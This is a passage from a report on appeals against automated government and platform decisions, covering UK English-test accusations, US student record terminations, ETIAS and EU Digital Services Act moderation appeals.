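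These experiments test people who make a first decision with advice, not people who decide appeals. Appeal reviewers have an advantage because somebody has told them the decision may be wrong. But they are also at a disadvantage because they know that the software and the organisation have both already decided against the person appealing.

### Does human oversight make matters worse?

Many policies treat a human decision-maker as the main protection against bad software. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 of them and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, such as spotting a wrong recommendation or judging how much weight to give it. It also argued that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, since an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the employee who signs off.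 That employee then takes the blame when something goes wrong with a system that other people chose.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and then produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the justification and the evidence before the agency went ahead. In South Africa, this would have required SASSA to show that its appeal could find wrong refusals before relying on the appeal to justify the bank check.

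There is also evidence that human intervention can reduce accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks and in cases where the AI alone outperformed people.

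But the algorithm is not always better. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made decisions less accurate. Michigan's fraud findings also held up better when staff had taken part than when MiDAS decided alone, though the two groups of cases may have differed.

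In the study by Angelova and colleagues, the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm were more likely to use relevant information that it did not have and less likely to overreact to striking events, which helps to explain the difference. Overriding a prediction on a hunch usually makes it worse. But most of the errors in benefits have been errors of fact, such as whose address was in the file, which fortnight someone earned the money in, or whose medicine the R200 paid for. A reviewer can correct these by finding out the answer, without needing better judgement than the software.

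So the evidence against overrides does not justify closing appeals, but it does count against a common compromise in which the reviewer receives only the software's output. This kind of review adds human inconsistency without adding information, and Green's objection applies most strongly to it.

### What a reviewer needs

A review must first allow new evidence. The person must be able to say what the record leaves out and attach any proof they have, and the reviewer must be able to open the original file and request records from others. SASSA already does some of this for its other grants, where applicants report their own means and may have to supply payslips or bank statements. It could also ask reviewers to read the person's account before seeing the software's conclusion, which would reduce that conclusion's influence on them.

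Reviewers also need time, and a rough estimate helps in judging van Eeden's warning about paralysis. If each of 10 million appeals a year took ten minutes, reviewers would spend about 1.7 million hours on them, the work of roughly 1,000 full-time staff. At half an hour each, the appeals would need about 3,100 staff. That would be expensive but not impossible for a scheme that pays out more than R30 billion a year, and the agency could reduce the expense by correcting the rule that produces most of the appeals. If it stopped counting money that applicants hold for other people, for instance, applicants rejected on that basis would have nothing to appeal.

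Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they find. The Dutch courts believed they lacked that authority in the childcare benefit cases. South African reviewers would need the power to disregard a deposit and to record the reason, so that the same person did not fail the check again the next month.

Independence matters because the organisation that made the decision often gains from letting it stand. Its reviewers may have targets to meet, as naviHealth's staff reportedly did, or be reluctant to contradict colleagues. But the SRD tribunal had members from outside the agency and still refused about 99% of appeals. Independence does little when the rules leave reviewers nothing to judge. Laws that require human review do not always demand all four of these things.

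An agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors by mixing 100 refusals that an audit has found to be wrong with ordinary appeals and counting how many the reviewers overturn. It should pay those applicants straight away and use copies of their files for the test. If reviewers overturn 90 of the 100, the appeal corrects most wrong refusals for people who reach it. South Africa's procedure would probably have overturned almost none of the refusals caused by counting somebody else's money as the applicant's.

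## Immigration: when there is no appeal, or it comes too late

South African grant applicants could at least file an appeal. Many people who are refused a visa or lose one cannot, because the law gives them no right to take the decision to a judge. Others may appeal only from abroad, away from their lawyers, witnesses and documents. Some lose their legal status, or leave the country under threat of removal, before anyone reviews their case. When a government cites national security, it can rely on evidence that the person never sees.

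Timing matters because immigration decisions are hard to undo. Unless a challenge has suspensive effect, which puts the decision on hold until the challenge is resolved, a student can win after the course has ended and the fees are lost.

### The English-test cases in Britain

In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed organised cheating in English tests that foreign students needed for British visas. Stand-ins took the speaking tests, and staff read out the answers to multiple-choice questions. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that provided the test, then ran voice recognition software over its recordings to find voices that appeared under more than one candidate's name.

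The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) reports that the software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests (88%). Two trained listeners checked each flagged recording, and ETS reported that they confirmed the software's result in only 58% of cases. After also looking at the pattern at each test centre, ETS declared 33,663 of the tests taken in Britain invalid, meaning there was clear evidence of cheating, and 22,476 questionable. It cleared 2,222.

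The Home Office, Britain's immigration ministry, revoked the visas of the people with invalid results whom it could identify, and told them to leave immediately. For two years it acted without an expert opinion on the software, which ETS had never used on this test and had not piloted. An expert for the National Union of Students estimated in 2015 that the software could have erred in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. The Home Office's expert concluded in 2016 that well under 1% of the people accused were innocent, or fewer than 350. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well the listeners performed.

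Cheating was certainly widespread. About 92% of the invalid tests had scores typical of fluent speakers, and courts convicted 25 people involved in organising the fraud. But the auditors also found 100 people with invalid speaking tests whose scores were too low for a student visa, which would be surprising if each had hired a fluent stand-in. A repeated voice also does not prove that the candidate arranged the fraud, since a corrupt test centre could have swapped the recording. In July 2016 experts for both sides said they could not be completely confident in the ETS data because the audio files lacked their original time, date and location stamps.

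An accused student's options depended on how and when the Home Office had acted. Some could appeal only after leaving Britain. In other cases the Home Office had withdrawn the visa through the student's college, and the courts later found that this had deprived students of their right to appeal. After April 2015 most could reach a tribunal only by making a separate human rights claim, for example about family life, and appealing when the Home Office refused it.

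The Court of Appeal accepted appeals from abroad as adequate in July 2015, but in December 2017 the courts ruled that such appeals did not adequately protect people's rights. A judge deciding whether someone cheated in an English test needs to hear that person speak. By March 2019, about 7,200 people who had taken the test had left the country voluntarily and about 2,500 had been forced out, though some may have left for unrelated reasons.

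Appeals from abroad also seem to have been of little use to foreign offenders whom the Home Office could deport before their appeals were heard. Britain's Supreme Court considered this power in *Kiarie and Byndloss* (2017). By the end of 2016, the Home Office had certified 1,175 people for such deportation. Only 72 of them, about 6%, had appealed from abroad, and none had yet won. Offenders may have weaker cases than students, but 6% is very low for people facing permanent exclusion.

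By March 2019, tribunals had heard roughly 12,500 appeals from people linked to suspect English tests, and appellants won about 40% of those that judges decided. As with health insurance, the reversal rate is not an error rate. An additional reason here is that someone who cheated could win a human rights appeal because they had a British child, while an innocent person without family in Britain could lose.

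The Home Office analysed its reasons for losing in only the first 385 cases. The appellant proved their innocence in 17%, and the Home Office failed to prove cheating in another 57%. If that 17% applied to all 2,664 appeals won by people with invalid results, about 450 appellants would have proved their innocence, though the true number may be lower because family life counted for more in later cases. That estimate is more than the 350 or so that the Home Office's expert had allowed for, and it leaves out everyone who never appealed.

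Judges have since become more confident in the voice evidence. In 2016 a tribunal found it only just sufficient to require the accused person to answer it. In *DK and RK* (2022), the Upper Tribunal called it amply sufficient, but held that the Home Office must still prove the fraud. The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS) casework instructions* quote the tribunal's finding that the process was "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable" in identifying a repeated voice. The accused person must answer this evidence years later, with whatever they can remember or document about the day of the test.

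No general review of the accusations has taken place, so errors have been corrected through separate hearings, which are still going on. A judge allowed one accused person's appeal in November 2024, and the Home Office challenged that decision in the Upper Tribunal (*UI-2025-000080*), more than ten years after the original broadcast.

### The visa streaming tool

Unlike the accused students, people whose visa applications went through the Home Office's "streaming tool" did not know what the Home Office believed about them. The tool rated each applicant green, yellow or red, according to EPIC's *UK Government Agrees to Stop Using ‘Visa Streaming’ Algorithm* (2020), and the rating affected how officials handled the application. It sorted cases partly by nationality. Foxglove, the campaign group behind the legal challenge, says in *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*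 that the Home Office used the tool for years on every visa application.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, argued that this was race discrimination and that the tool's ratings affected the refusal data used to set later ratings. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) sets out the argument. Suppose 10% of applicants from each of two countries should be refused. Because the tool marks applicants from one country red, officials examine them more suspiciously and refuse 20%. In the next review of the data, that country has twice the refusal rate of the other, which seems to justify the red rating.

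Someone refused a visa this way might have been able to request a review. But the refusal did not list the rating as a reason, so the applicant could not dispute it, and a reviewer looking at one file could not see that officials had treated another nationality more leniently. The tool ended because an organisation with lawyers challenged the whole system. *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020) reports that government lawyers wrote on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool pending a redesign. *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Euronews, 2020) reports that the Home Office rejected the allegations. No court ruled on them. Suspending the tool did not by itself reopen any past refusal.

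### Student records in the United States, 2025–2026

The US government uses the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS) to track whether foreign students are keeping to the terms of their stay. In spring 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the names of just under 1.3 million students through the National Crime Information Center, a police database. The check compared records in bulk and used no machine learning. The database includes people who were arrested but never charged, as well as missing persons.

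Andre Watson, a senior official at the department, said the comparison produced more than 16,000 hits (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). He said staff checked whether the two records in each hit belonged to the same person, sorted the cases by charge and outcome, and sent about 6,400 names to the State Department, which issues visas.

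At 4:58 pm on 1 April, DHS sent the State Department a list of 735 names. The State Department replied at 3:35 pm the next day, asking how to prioritise revoking the visas that were still valid and asking DHS to terminate the SEVIS records of students whose visas had expired. Students need a valid visa only to enter the country, so it is normal for one to expire during their stay. Fifteen minutes after the reply, a DHS division chief ordered staff to terminate the records of everyone on the list. Akshar Patel was on it because of a reckless driving citation for speeding. The case had been dismissed, and he had already told the government about it at least twice.

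DHS terminated about 5,500 student records between January and early May, compared with about six in all of 2024, according to *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, a March 2026 decision of the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Students got no warning and generally found out from their universities. The stated reason was that they had failed to maintain their status, and the department's website said such students had to apply for reinstatement or leave immediately. Government lawyers later told the court that Patel had been lawfully present throughout, that the termination was only a "red flag" for schools and agencies to follow up, and that staff had not picked the best reason from the menu.

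The agency offered no appeal. The Privacy Act, which lets people sue over inaccurate federal records, excludes most foreign nationals. Students' only remaining option was federal court, if they could pay a lawyer. Dozens of lawsuits followed within weeks, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics. Many judges ordered the government to reactivate records. On 25 April it reversed course, and it then restored all the records it had terminated under the initiative, including those of students who had not sued.

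The identity matching was quite accurate. A later check found 23 cases in which the police record belonged to someone else, or about 0.4% if all 23 were among the 6,400 names sent to the State Department. The main error was treating a match as a breach of visa terms. Under the regulations, a crime counts as a failure to maintain status only if the person is convicted of a violent offence that carries more than a year in prison. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy's police entry was for a shoplifting charge, marked in capital letters as dismissed. Like Robodebt's averaging, the process would have passed a test of whether the software did what officials wanted.

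The newest ruling on the initiative is *Mashatti v. Lyons*, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued on 9 July 2026. Manoj Mashatti, a data engineer from India, was arrested for drink-driving in 2022, and a court dismissed the charge after a period of probation. A DHS official stated that the department did not know the outcome of the charge when it matched his record, but the department still ended the record.

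The government argued that there was nothing left to decide because it had restored the record. The court disagreed, partly because the system still shows the termination and partly because Mashatti's visa remains revoked. The State Department revoked about 3,000 visas during the initiative. Judges can order DHS to restore a student's record, but American law generally bars them from reviewing an individual visa revocation. A student can therefore stay and study but may be unable to return after visiting a sick parent abroad.

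A case in Massachusetts may avoid that bar. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*, Judge Saris ruled in March 2026 that an alliance of universities could challenge the policy of revoking visas based on database hits, because it was not contesting any individual revocation. The State Department has continued to revoke student visas, and reported 8,000 revocations over 2025, most of them after encounters with the police, according to AIP's *Developments following reactivations*.

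### Evidence the person cannot see

Patel's lawyers could read the emails that ended his record, but in security cases lawyers often cannot read the evidence against their client. Britain sends immigration appeals involving national security to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, where the government can rely on closed material that neither the person nor their own lawyer may read. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, reads it and argues on the person's behalf. After reading it, the advocate normally cannot discuss it with them.

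Suppose a watchlist match wrongly places a man at a meeting in Istanbul on 3 May, when he was in hospital in Leeds. His special advocate knows the date but not that he was in hospital, and the man doesn't know that the date matters. Mistaken identity is usually the easiest error for a person to disprove, but they lose the chance to do so when the allegation is secret. The European Court of Human Rights recognised part of this problem in *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), when it held that people detained on security grounds must know enough of the allegations to give their advocate useful instructions.

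The EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to software in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about automated screening of airline passengers. It held that people must be able to understand how the screening criteria work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The judge must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the person, unless state security is at stake. That exception is wide, but even when it applies, a judge can compare the data with the decision.

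### From tribunal appeal to internal review

Before 2014, people refused a British visa could often appeal to an independent tribunal. The Immigration Act 2014 cut the types of decision that could be appealed from 17 to four, according to *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Tuckett, 2026). Asylum and human rights claims kept the right of appeal. Most work and study cases got an £80 administrative review instead, in which another Home Office official checks the decision for errors.

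Keeping the tribunal for asylum seekers has become more important now that the Home Office is using AI in asylum casework. In a pilot evaluated in 2025, the Home Office used a language model to summarise asylum interviews, and removed 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. If a wrong summary leads to a refusal, the applicant can still tell a judge what they said in the interview.

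Success rates dropped sharply after the change. Judges had previously allowed roughly half of immigration appeals. In early inspectorate figures, administrative reviews succeeded in about 8% of cases for people refused inside Britain and about a fifth of cases for overseas and border decisions. Between 2021 and 2024, reviewers overturned 141 of 1,010 border decisions (14%), according to the Home Office's *Review of appeals process changes in the Immigration Act 2014* (2026).

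The loss of an independent judge may not be the whole explanation, because several other things changed at the same time. Reviewers can rarely accept new evidence. If an official refused someone for lacking credibility, the reviewer considers only whether that view was unreasonable, while a judge could hear the person and make a new decision. Tuckett quotes the inspectorate's 2019 finding that review was "of little or no value" in such cases. An £80 online form may also attract weaker challenges than a tribunal hearing would.

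The ban on new evidence cannot explain the whole drop. According to the government's 2013 plan, tribunals already refused new evidence in appeals by people inside Britain under the points-based system, which covered most work and study visas. This group was the first to move from appeals to review. If its appeals had succeeded about as often as others, something else must explain the drop, such as the judge's independence, the hearing, or the different test for credibility.

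Other evidence suggests that internal reviewers can overturn many decisions if the rules let them. Reiss Edwards, a law firm, reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, found that about 89.5% of a small sample of reviews had succeeded by September 2019. The sample seems to come from the EU Settlement Scheme, which gave EU citizens the right to stay after Brexit. The scheme used automated checks of tax and benefit records to confirm residence, and people whose residence the records didn't show could send reviewers new proof. These reviewers were no more independent than in other cases, but they could fill gaps in the data, and the Home Office wanted eligible people to succeed.

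Independence therefore probably matters most when the department has a reason to refuse, and when the dispute is about whom to believe. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to give officials and judges the same files under the same rules of evidence.

Internal review has also lost the advantage of speed. The government promised answers within 28 days, compared with 16 weeks for a typical work or study appeal in 2013, and mostly met that target until 2019. By 2024 the average was 362 days. The Home Office attributes the delay to rising numbers and to the Settlement Scheme cases, where reviewers had to assess new evidence. An applicant who leaves Britain during the wait, even to go home for a funeral, is treated as having withdrawn the review.

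The Home Office estimates that the change saved taxpayers £182 million over ten years. This is the £217 million that the courts saved, less a £35 million shortfall at the Home Office. The estimate assumes that everyone who asked for a review would otherwise have appealed. If only half would have, the saving falls to about £74 million.

### Why states limit appeals

Before the 2014 Act, people lodged nearly 120,000 appeals a year with the immigration tribunal. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that the tribunal had 79,000 open cases in March 2025 and took an average of 49 weeks to resolve one. Genuine applicants also suffer from these delays.

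States also fear that people will file hopeless challenges to postpone departure. The Home Office gave this reason for refusing to reconsider in-country decisions in full unless applicants identified a specific error. The fear is reasonable, since a person's existing permission normally continues while a review is pending. But the incentive to file depends on how quickly the government decides. A hopeless application gained the applicant four weeks in 2015 and about a year in 2024. Faster decisions would deter abuse without disadvantaging people with good cases.

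Under European human rights law, whether a state must wait for an appeal before removing someone depends on how serious the harm from a wrong removal would be. If someone has an arguable claim that removal would expose them to torture or similar treatment, the European Court of Human Rights requires the state to wait for the outcome. It does not require this automatically in cases about family life. Most students and workers have even less protection, although a wrong removal can cost them years of fees.

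The broadest argument is that foreigners have no right to enter a country, so a state that refuses them takes nothing they were owed. This is why American judges defer so heavily to visa decisions. The argument is strongest for first-time applicants abroad and weaker for someone like Bushireddy, who had lived and studied in the country for years with permission and could lose her career over a dismissed charge. Even for first-time applicants, the state's freedom to choose its visitors does not justify refusing someone because a computer confused them with somebody else.

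### The EU's promised safeguards

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will give a right of appeal to people in that position. Travellers from visa-free countries will need a €20 authorisation to visit 30 European countries. Under Regulation 2018/1240, software compares each application with EU and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk rules. It approves the application automatically if it finds nothing.

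Software cannot refuse an applicant. If it finds a match, staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU border agency, check whether the record belongs to the applicant. If it does, or if they are still unsure, officials in a member state examine the case. These officials must assess each person individually and may not refuse anyone solely because a risk rule produced a hit. Most applicants should have an answer within four days, though it can take up to 30 if officials want an interview. If officials refuse an application, they must state the grounds and explain how to appeal.

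On paper, these safeguards are better than anything the American students had, and a person checks the match before any harm is done. How well the check works will depend on whether staff examine the match or defer to it. The EU has postponed the launch several times. Its timetable set the launch for the last quarter of 2026, followed by at least six months in which travellers without an authorisation can still enter if they meet the other conditions. There are no refusal or appeal figures yet to test the safeguards.

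The appeal is the weakest part. Applicants must appeal in the country that refused them, under its law, so deadlines, costs and languages will vary. If Portugal refused a Brazilian woman two weeks before her sister's wedding in Lisbon, she could appeal there, but the wedding would be over long before a court ruled. She could also pay another €20 and apply again, but the new application would produce the same hit unless somebody had corrected the record or rule behind the first refusal.

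## Content moderation: appeals by the million

Someone whose post a social media platform removes can usually appeal by pressing a button, whereas a traveller whom Portugal refused under ETIAS would have to appeal in a foreign country. Users in the European Union appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in about two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. By comparison, patients in Medicare Advantage appealed about 470,000 denials in 2024.

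The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users this right of appeal. It covers posts that platforms remove as illegal and posts that break the platforms' own rules. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms. The Commission enforces the Act against the largest platforms, those that 10% of the EU population visit each month, and national authorities deal with the others (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

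### From detection to court

Most decisions begin with software. Platforms compare uploads with digital fingerprints of images and videos they have already banned, and use machine-learning classifiers to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. A platform might remove every post that scores above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a moderator, and leave the rest alone. Lowering the removal threshold catches more harmful posts but removes more innocent ones. In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU, and software acted on 93.8% of violating content before any person had looked at it, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

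A platform can also show a post to fewer people, stop paying its author or suspend the account. In each case, Article 17 of the DSA requires it to send the user a statement of reasons that describes the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule that the post broke, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision. The statement must be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively.

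Platforms file a copy of each statement, without personal data, in a public database. The eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million in the second half of 2025, about 3.4 million a day, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). The paper also cites earlier studies that found platforms mostly referred to their terms of service without naming the provision. A user told only that a post broke the terms of service is little better off than the TennCare members whose notices cited 95 pages of rules.

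Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same right. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must give reasons for its answer, and qualified staff must supervise the process, which may not rely solely on automated means.

Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to any outside body that a national regulator has certified. Eleven of these bodies were operating in September 2026, and none charged users (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026, *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System*). The platform pays whether it wins or loses. The body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must deal with it in good faith, but its decision is not binding.

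Users may also go to court at any stage, though few would sue over a single post. In July 2024 a Dutch court found that X had restricted the visibility of Danny Mekić's account without giving him the reasons that Article 17 requires.

### What the human reviewer has to do

Article 20 forbids fully automated answers to complaints, but does not specify how long a person must spend on each one or what they must read. At one minute each, the 165 million complaints would have taken about 800 full-time reviewers two years. Companies of this size could afford that, but a minute may not be enough to understand a joke in Slovak or a dispute between two neighbours. A reviewer who clicked through complaints as fast as Cigna's doctors reportedly signed refusals might still satisfy a literal reading of the rule.

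Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a person was involved. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research in which Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, while their entries in the public database described the same kinds of action as not fully automated. The European Parliament written question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asked the Commission in January 2026 how it enforces the ban on automated answers.

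A human reviewer also needs new arguments or evidence to consider. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain their appeals or attach evidence. They were in much the same position as South Africa's grant applicants, whose appeals repeated the original check. Meta, which owns both platforms, denied breaking the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

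Meta has since promised to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, such as proof that a Facebook page belongs to them. The Commission made those promises legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). It has not found that Meta now complies with all the rules on reporting content (Ströbele Romero, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, 2026). Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will look at the files and how much of that work software will do.

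### What platforms report about themselves

Since July 2025, platforms have had to publish their moderation figures in a common format, so the reports for the second half of that year are the first that outsiders can compare easily. TikTok reports 97.6% accuracy for its automated decisions. It removed 112 million items in those six months, 93.8% of them automatically, so an error rate of 2.4% means about 2.5 million mistakes. The real number could be much higher, depending on how TikTok measures accuracy. If it counts every removal that nobody successfully challenged as accurate, it misses all the mistakes that users never appealed.

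The common format has not made the data reliable. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms. X filed almost no statements of reasons for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was about 31 days. TikTok filed none on 36 days. Because of such delays, a researcher who counted a platform's decisions in July could get a very different number from one who waited until the autumn.

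Platforms must also report how many people they suspend from the complaint system. Under Article 23, if someone often files manifestly unfounded complaints, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable time. It must judge each case individually, considering the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the person's total, and the person's intent. The rule has become more useful now that a chatbot can write a hundred appeals in a few minutes.

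The weakness is that the platform decides which complaints are unfounded. Suppose software wrongly removes 20 pictures by a photographer whose nudes follow the rules, and reviewers wrongly reject all 20 complaints. The platform's records now show someone whose complaints always fail. If the platform then suspends the photographer from its complaint system, a count of suspensions would include them alongside people who were abusing the system. Requiring complaints to be "manifestly" unfounded should prevent this, but only if reviewers notice that their reading of the rule is open to dispute. The photographer could still go to an outside body, because the suspension covers only the platform's own complaint system.

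### Appeals Centre Europe

The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. Their caseload has since grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe in Ireland, one of the largest, started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). Its staff decide whether a platform followed its own policies, and they interpret those policies with reference to human rights.

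Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 counts more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit and contained enough information. The Centre made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. After reviewing the content, it upheld the platform 1,193 times (12%) and overturned it 1,714 times (17%). In the other 7,378 cases (72%) the platform did not send the content, and the Centre made a default decision in the user's favour.

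Users therefore won 88% of all the cases, but only 59% of those in which the Centre saw the content. The 88% mostly measures whether platforms answered the Centre's requests. Even the 59% depends on the kind of dispute:

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decisions after reviewing content | Platform overturned on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account restored | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
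| Their own post restored | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Somebody else's post removed | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

Bans affect people most, but the Centre reviewed fewer than 3% of the eligible disputes about them. To judge a suspension, it asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find it, or sent something of little use, such as the text of the user's profile. Some argued, wrongly according to the Centre, that repeatedly sharing possibly violating content fell outside Article 21. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

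The Centre's request may not suit every case. Most of the suspended accounts had supposedly broken the platforms' account policies, and a platform that bans someone for running a fake account may be relying on how the account behaved rather than on any post. In that case, the platform could send the evidence it did use. The 35% also cannot be applied to the thousands of suspensions that the Centre never reviewed, because platforms may have sent the files that were easiest to find or defend.

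### Why a default win may restore nothing

Suppose Instagram bans a wedding photographer and rejects her complaint. She goes to Appeals Centre Europe, which asks Instagram for the post behind the ban. If Instagram doesn't supply it within 30 days, the Centre can decide the case in her favour. The Centre hasn't seen the post, so its decision establishes only that Instagram failed to supply it. Instagram can leave her account closed. She is also no better prepared for court, because the decision contains no reasoning about whether she broke a rule.

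*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports 2025 figures from User Rights, another certified body, that suggest how often this happens. In disputes where a platform should have supplied content it had restricted, User Rights made 66% of its decisions without the information it needed, and nearly all of those decisions favoured the user. Eder, Russo and their colleagues work either for User Rights or for a company that sells moderation software.

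Platforms differed sharply in how they responded to User Rights decisions. The final outcome matched the decision in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and about 13% of Meta cases, including those in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Users got their account or post restored, or the post they had reported taken down, in 69% of TikTok cases, 53% of LinkedIn cases and fewer than 7% of Meta cases.

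Appeals Centre Europe cannot give a comparable figure because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did in response to its decisions. It ruled on more than 1,000 disputes from three civil society groups about posts that platforms had left up, and knows of only a handful of decisions that the platforms carried out. In one successful case, a Czech photographer went to the Centre in December 2025 to dispute Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre found for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

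Legislators made the decisions non-binding because, as Sullivan and colleagues write, experts and policymakers feared that a binding system would hand the work of courts to private bodies. Binding default decisions would also reopen a scammer's account whenever a platform failed to find a file in time. But under the present rule, a platform that ignores a request does better than one that sends the content and loses, because it can avoid any outside judgement on its decision. The European Commission can fine a platform that fails to cooperate in good faith, although it is harder to prove bad faith than to prove that a file never arrived. The Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, produced by outside researchers and published in November 2026, lists the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions among its five problem areas.

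### YouTube's privacy objection

In October 2025 YouTube told Courthouse News that it withheld content from Appeals Centre Europe because the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards (*EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, 2025). It refused to hand over the data until the Centre signed an agreement that protected users' privacy and met EU data protection law. By August 2025 the Centre had been able to decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*.

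The objection has some weight. A video can show children, neighbours or patients who never agreed to let a third organisation see it, and the uploader cannot consent for them. But the objection mattered most to people whose videos YouTube had removed. The Centre can open a video that is still online from its link, so it could hear complaints that YouTube had left something up. Once YouTube has removed a video, the link no longer works, and only YouTube holds a copy that the Centre can be sure is the original.

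The two sides have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first files. A contract could therefore resolve the privacy obstacle, though users had to wait nearly a year or more for it. YouTube still maintains that the DSA does not cover comments, which would leave people with no outside appeal over them.

### Account bans in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Meta acknowledged that a technical error had wrongly suspended some Facebook groups, but told the BBC that it had no evidence of a wider increase in mistakes. The next month the BBC reported that Instagram had wrongly accused some users of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Their ordinary appeals had failed, and Meta restored their accounts after journalists asked about them, a route that most people do not have.

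Complaints continued in 2026, when Repro Uncensored recorded more than 700 reports across Europe, over 360 of them from EU countries. Dimitratou told Ströbele Romero that account holders had mostly failed to get meaningful redress under the DSA. People who seek out a campaign group are not a random sample, so the number of reports does not measure how often Meta bans the wrong person. The 14,000 requests about suspended accounts that Appeals Centre Europe received between June 2025 and March 2026 have the same limitation, and many of them fell outside its remit. For example, it does not take disputes about hacked accounts, even from people who want to recover an account that a hacker used to post scams.

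The new text box should help some of these users. Dimitratou also wants a deadline for Meta to lift wrongful bans, because the commitments set none. The Commission has no open case on Meta's complaint routes, though it can open one.

Meta created and paid for its own outside reviewer, the Oversight Board. The Board chooses a small number of cases, and Meta has agreed to carry out its rulings on individual posts, so it has more power over those posts than the bodies that the DSA created. Its wider policy recommendations are only advisory. In its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Meta said it had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025 and announced that the Board would, for the first time, review Meta's approach to disabling accounts. That review could change a rule for everyone, but the Board takes too few cases to hear appeals from the thousands of people banned under it.

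### No right of appeal in the United States

If Facebook bans a user in Belgium, the law entitles them to a statement of reasons, an answer that does not come from software alone, and review by an outside body, whereas a user banned in the United States can use whatever appeal Meta chooses to offer.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for what users post, and courts have also applied it to removals. In *Fyk v. Facebook* (2020), a federal appeals court used it to dismiss a man's suit over Facebook's treatment of his pages. The First Amendment does not help such users either, because it restricts the government, not private companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that, among other things, required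 large platforms to explain removals to users. The Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts without deciding whether those duties were constitutional.

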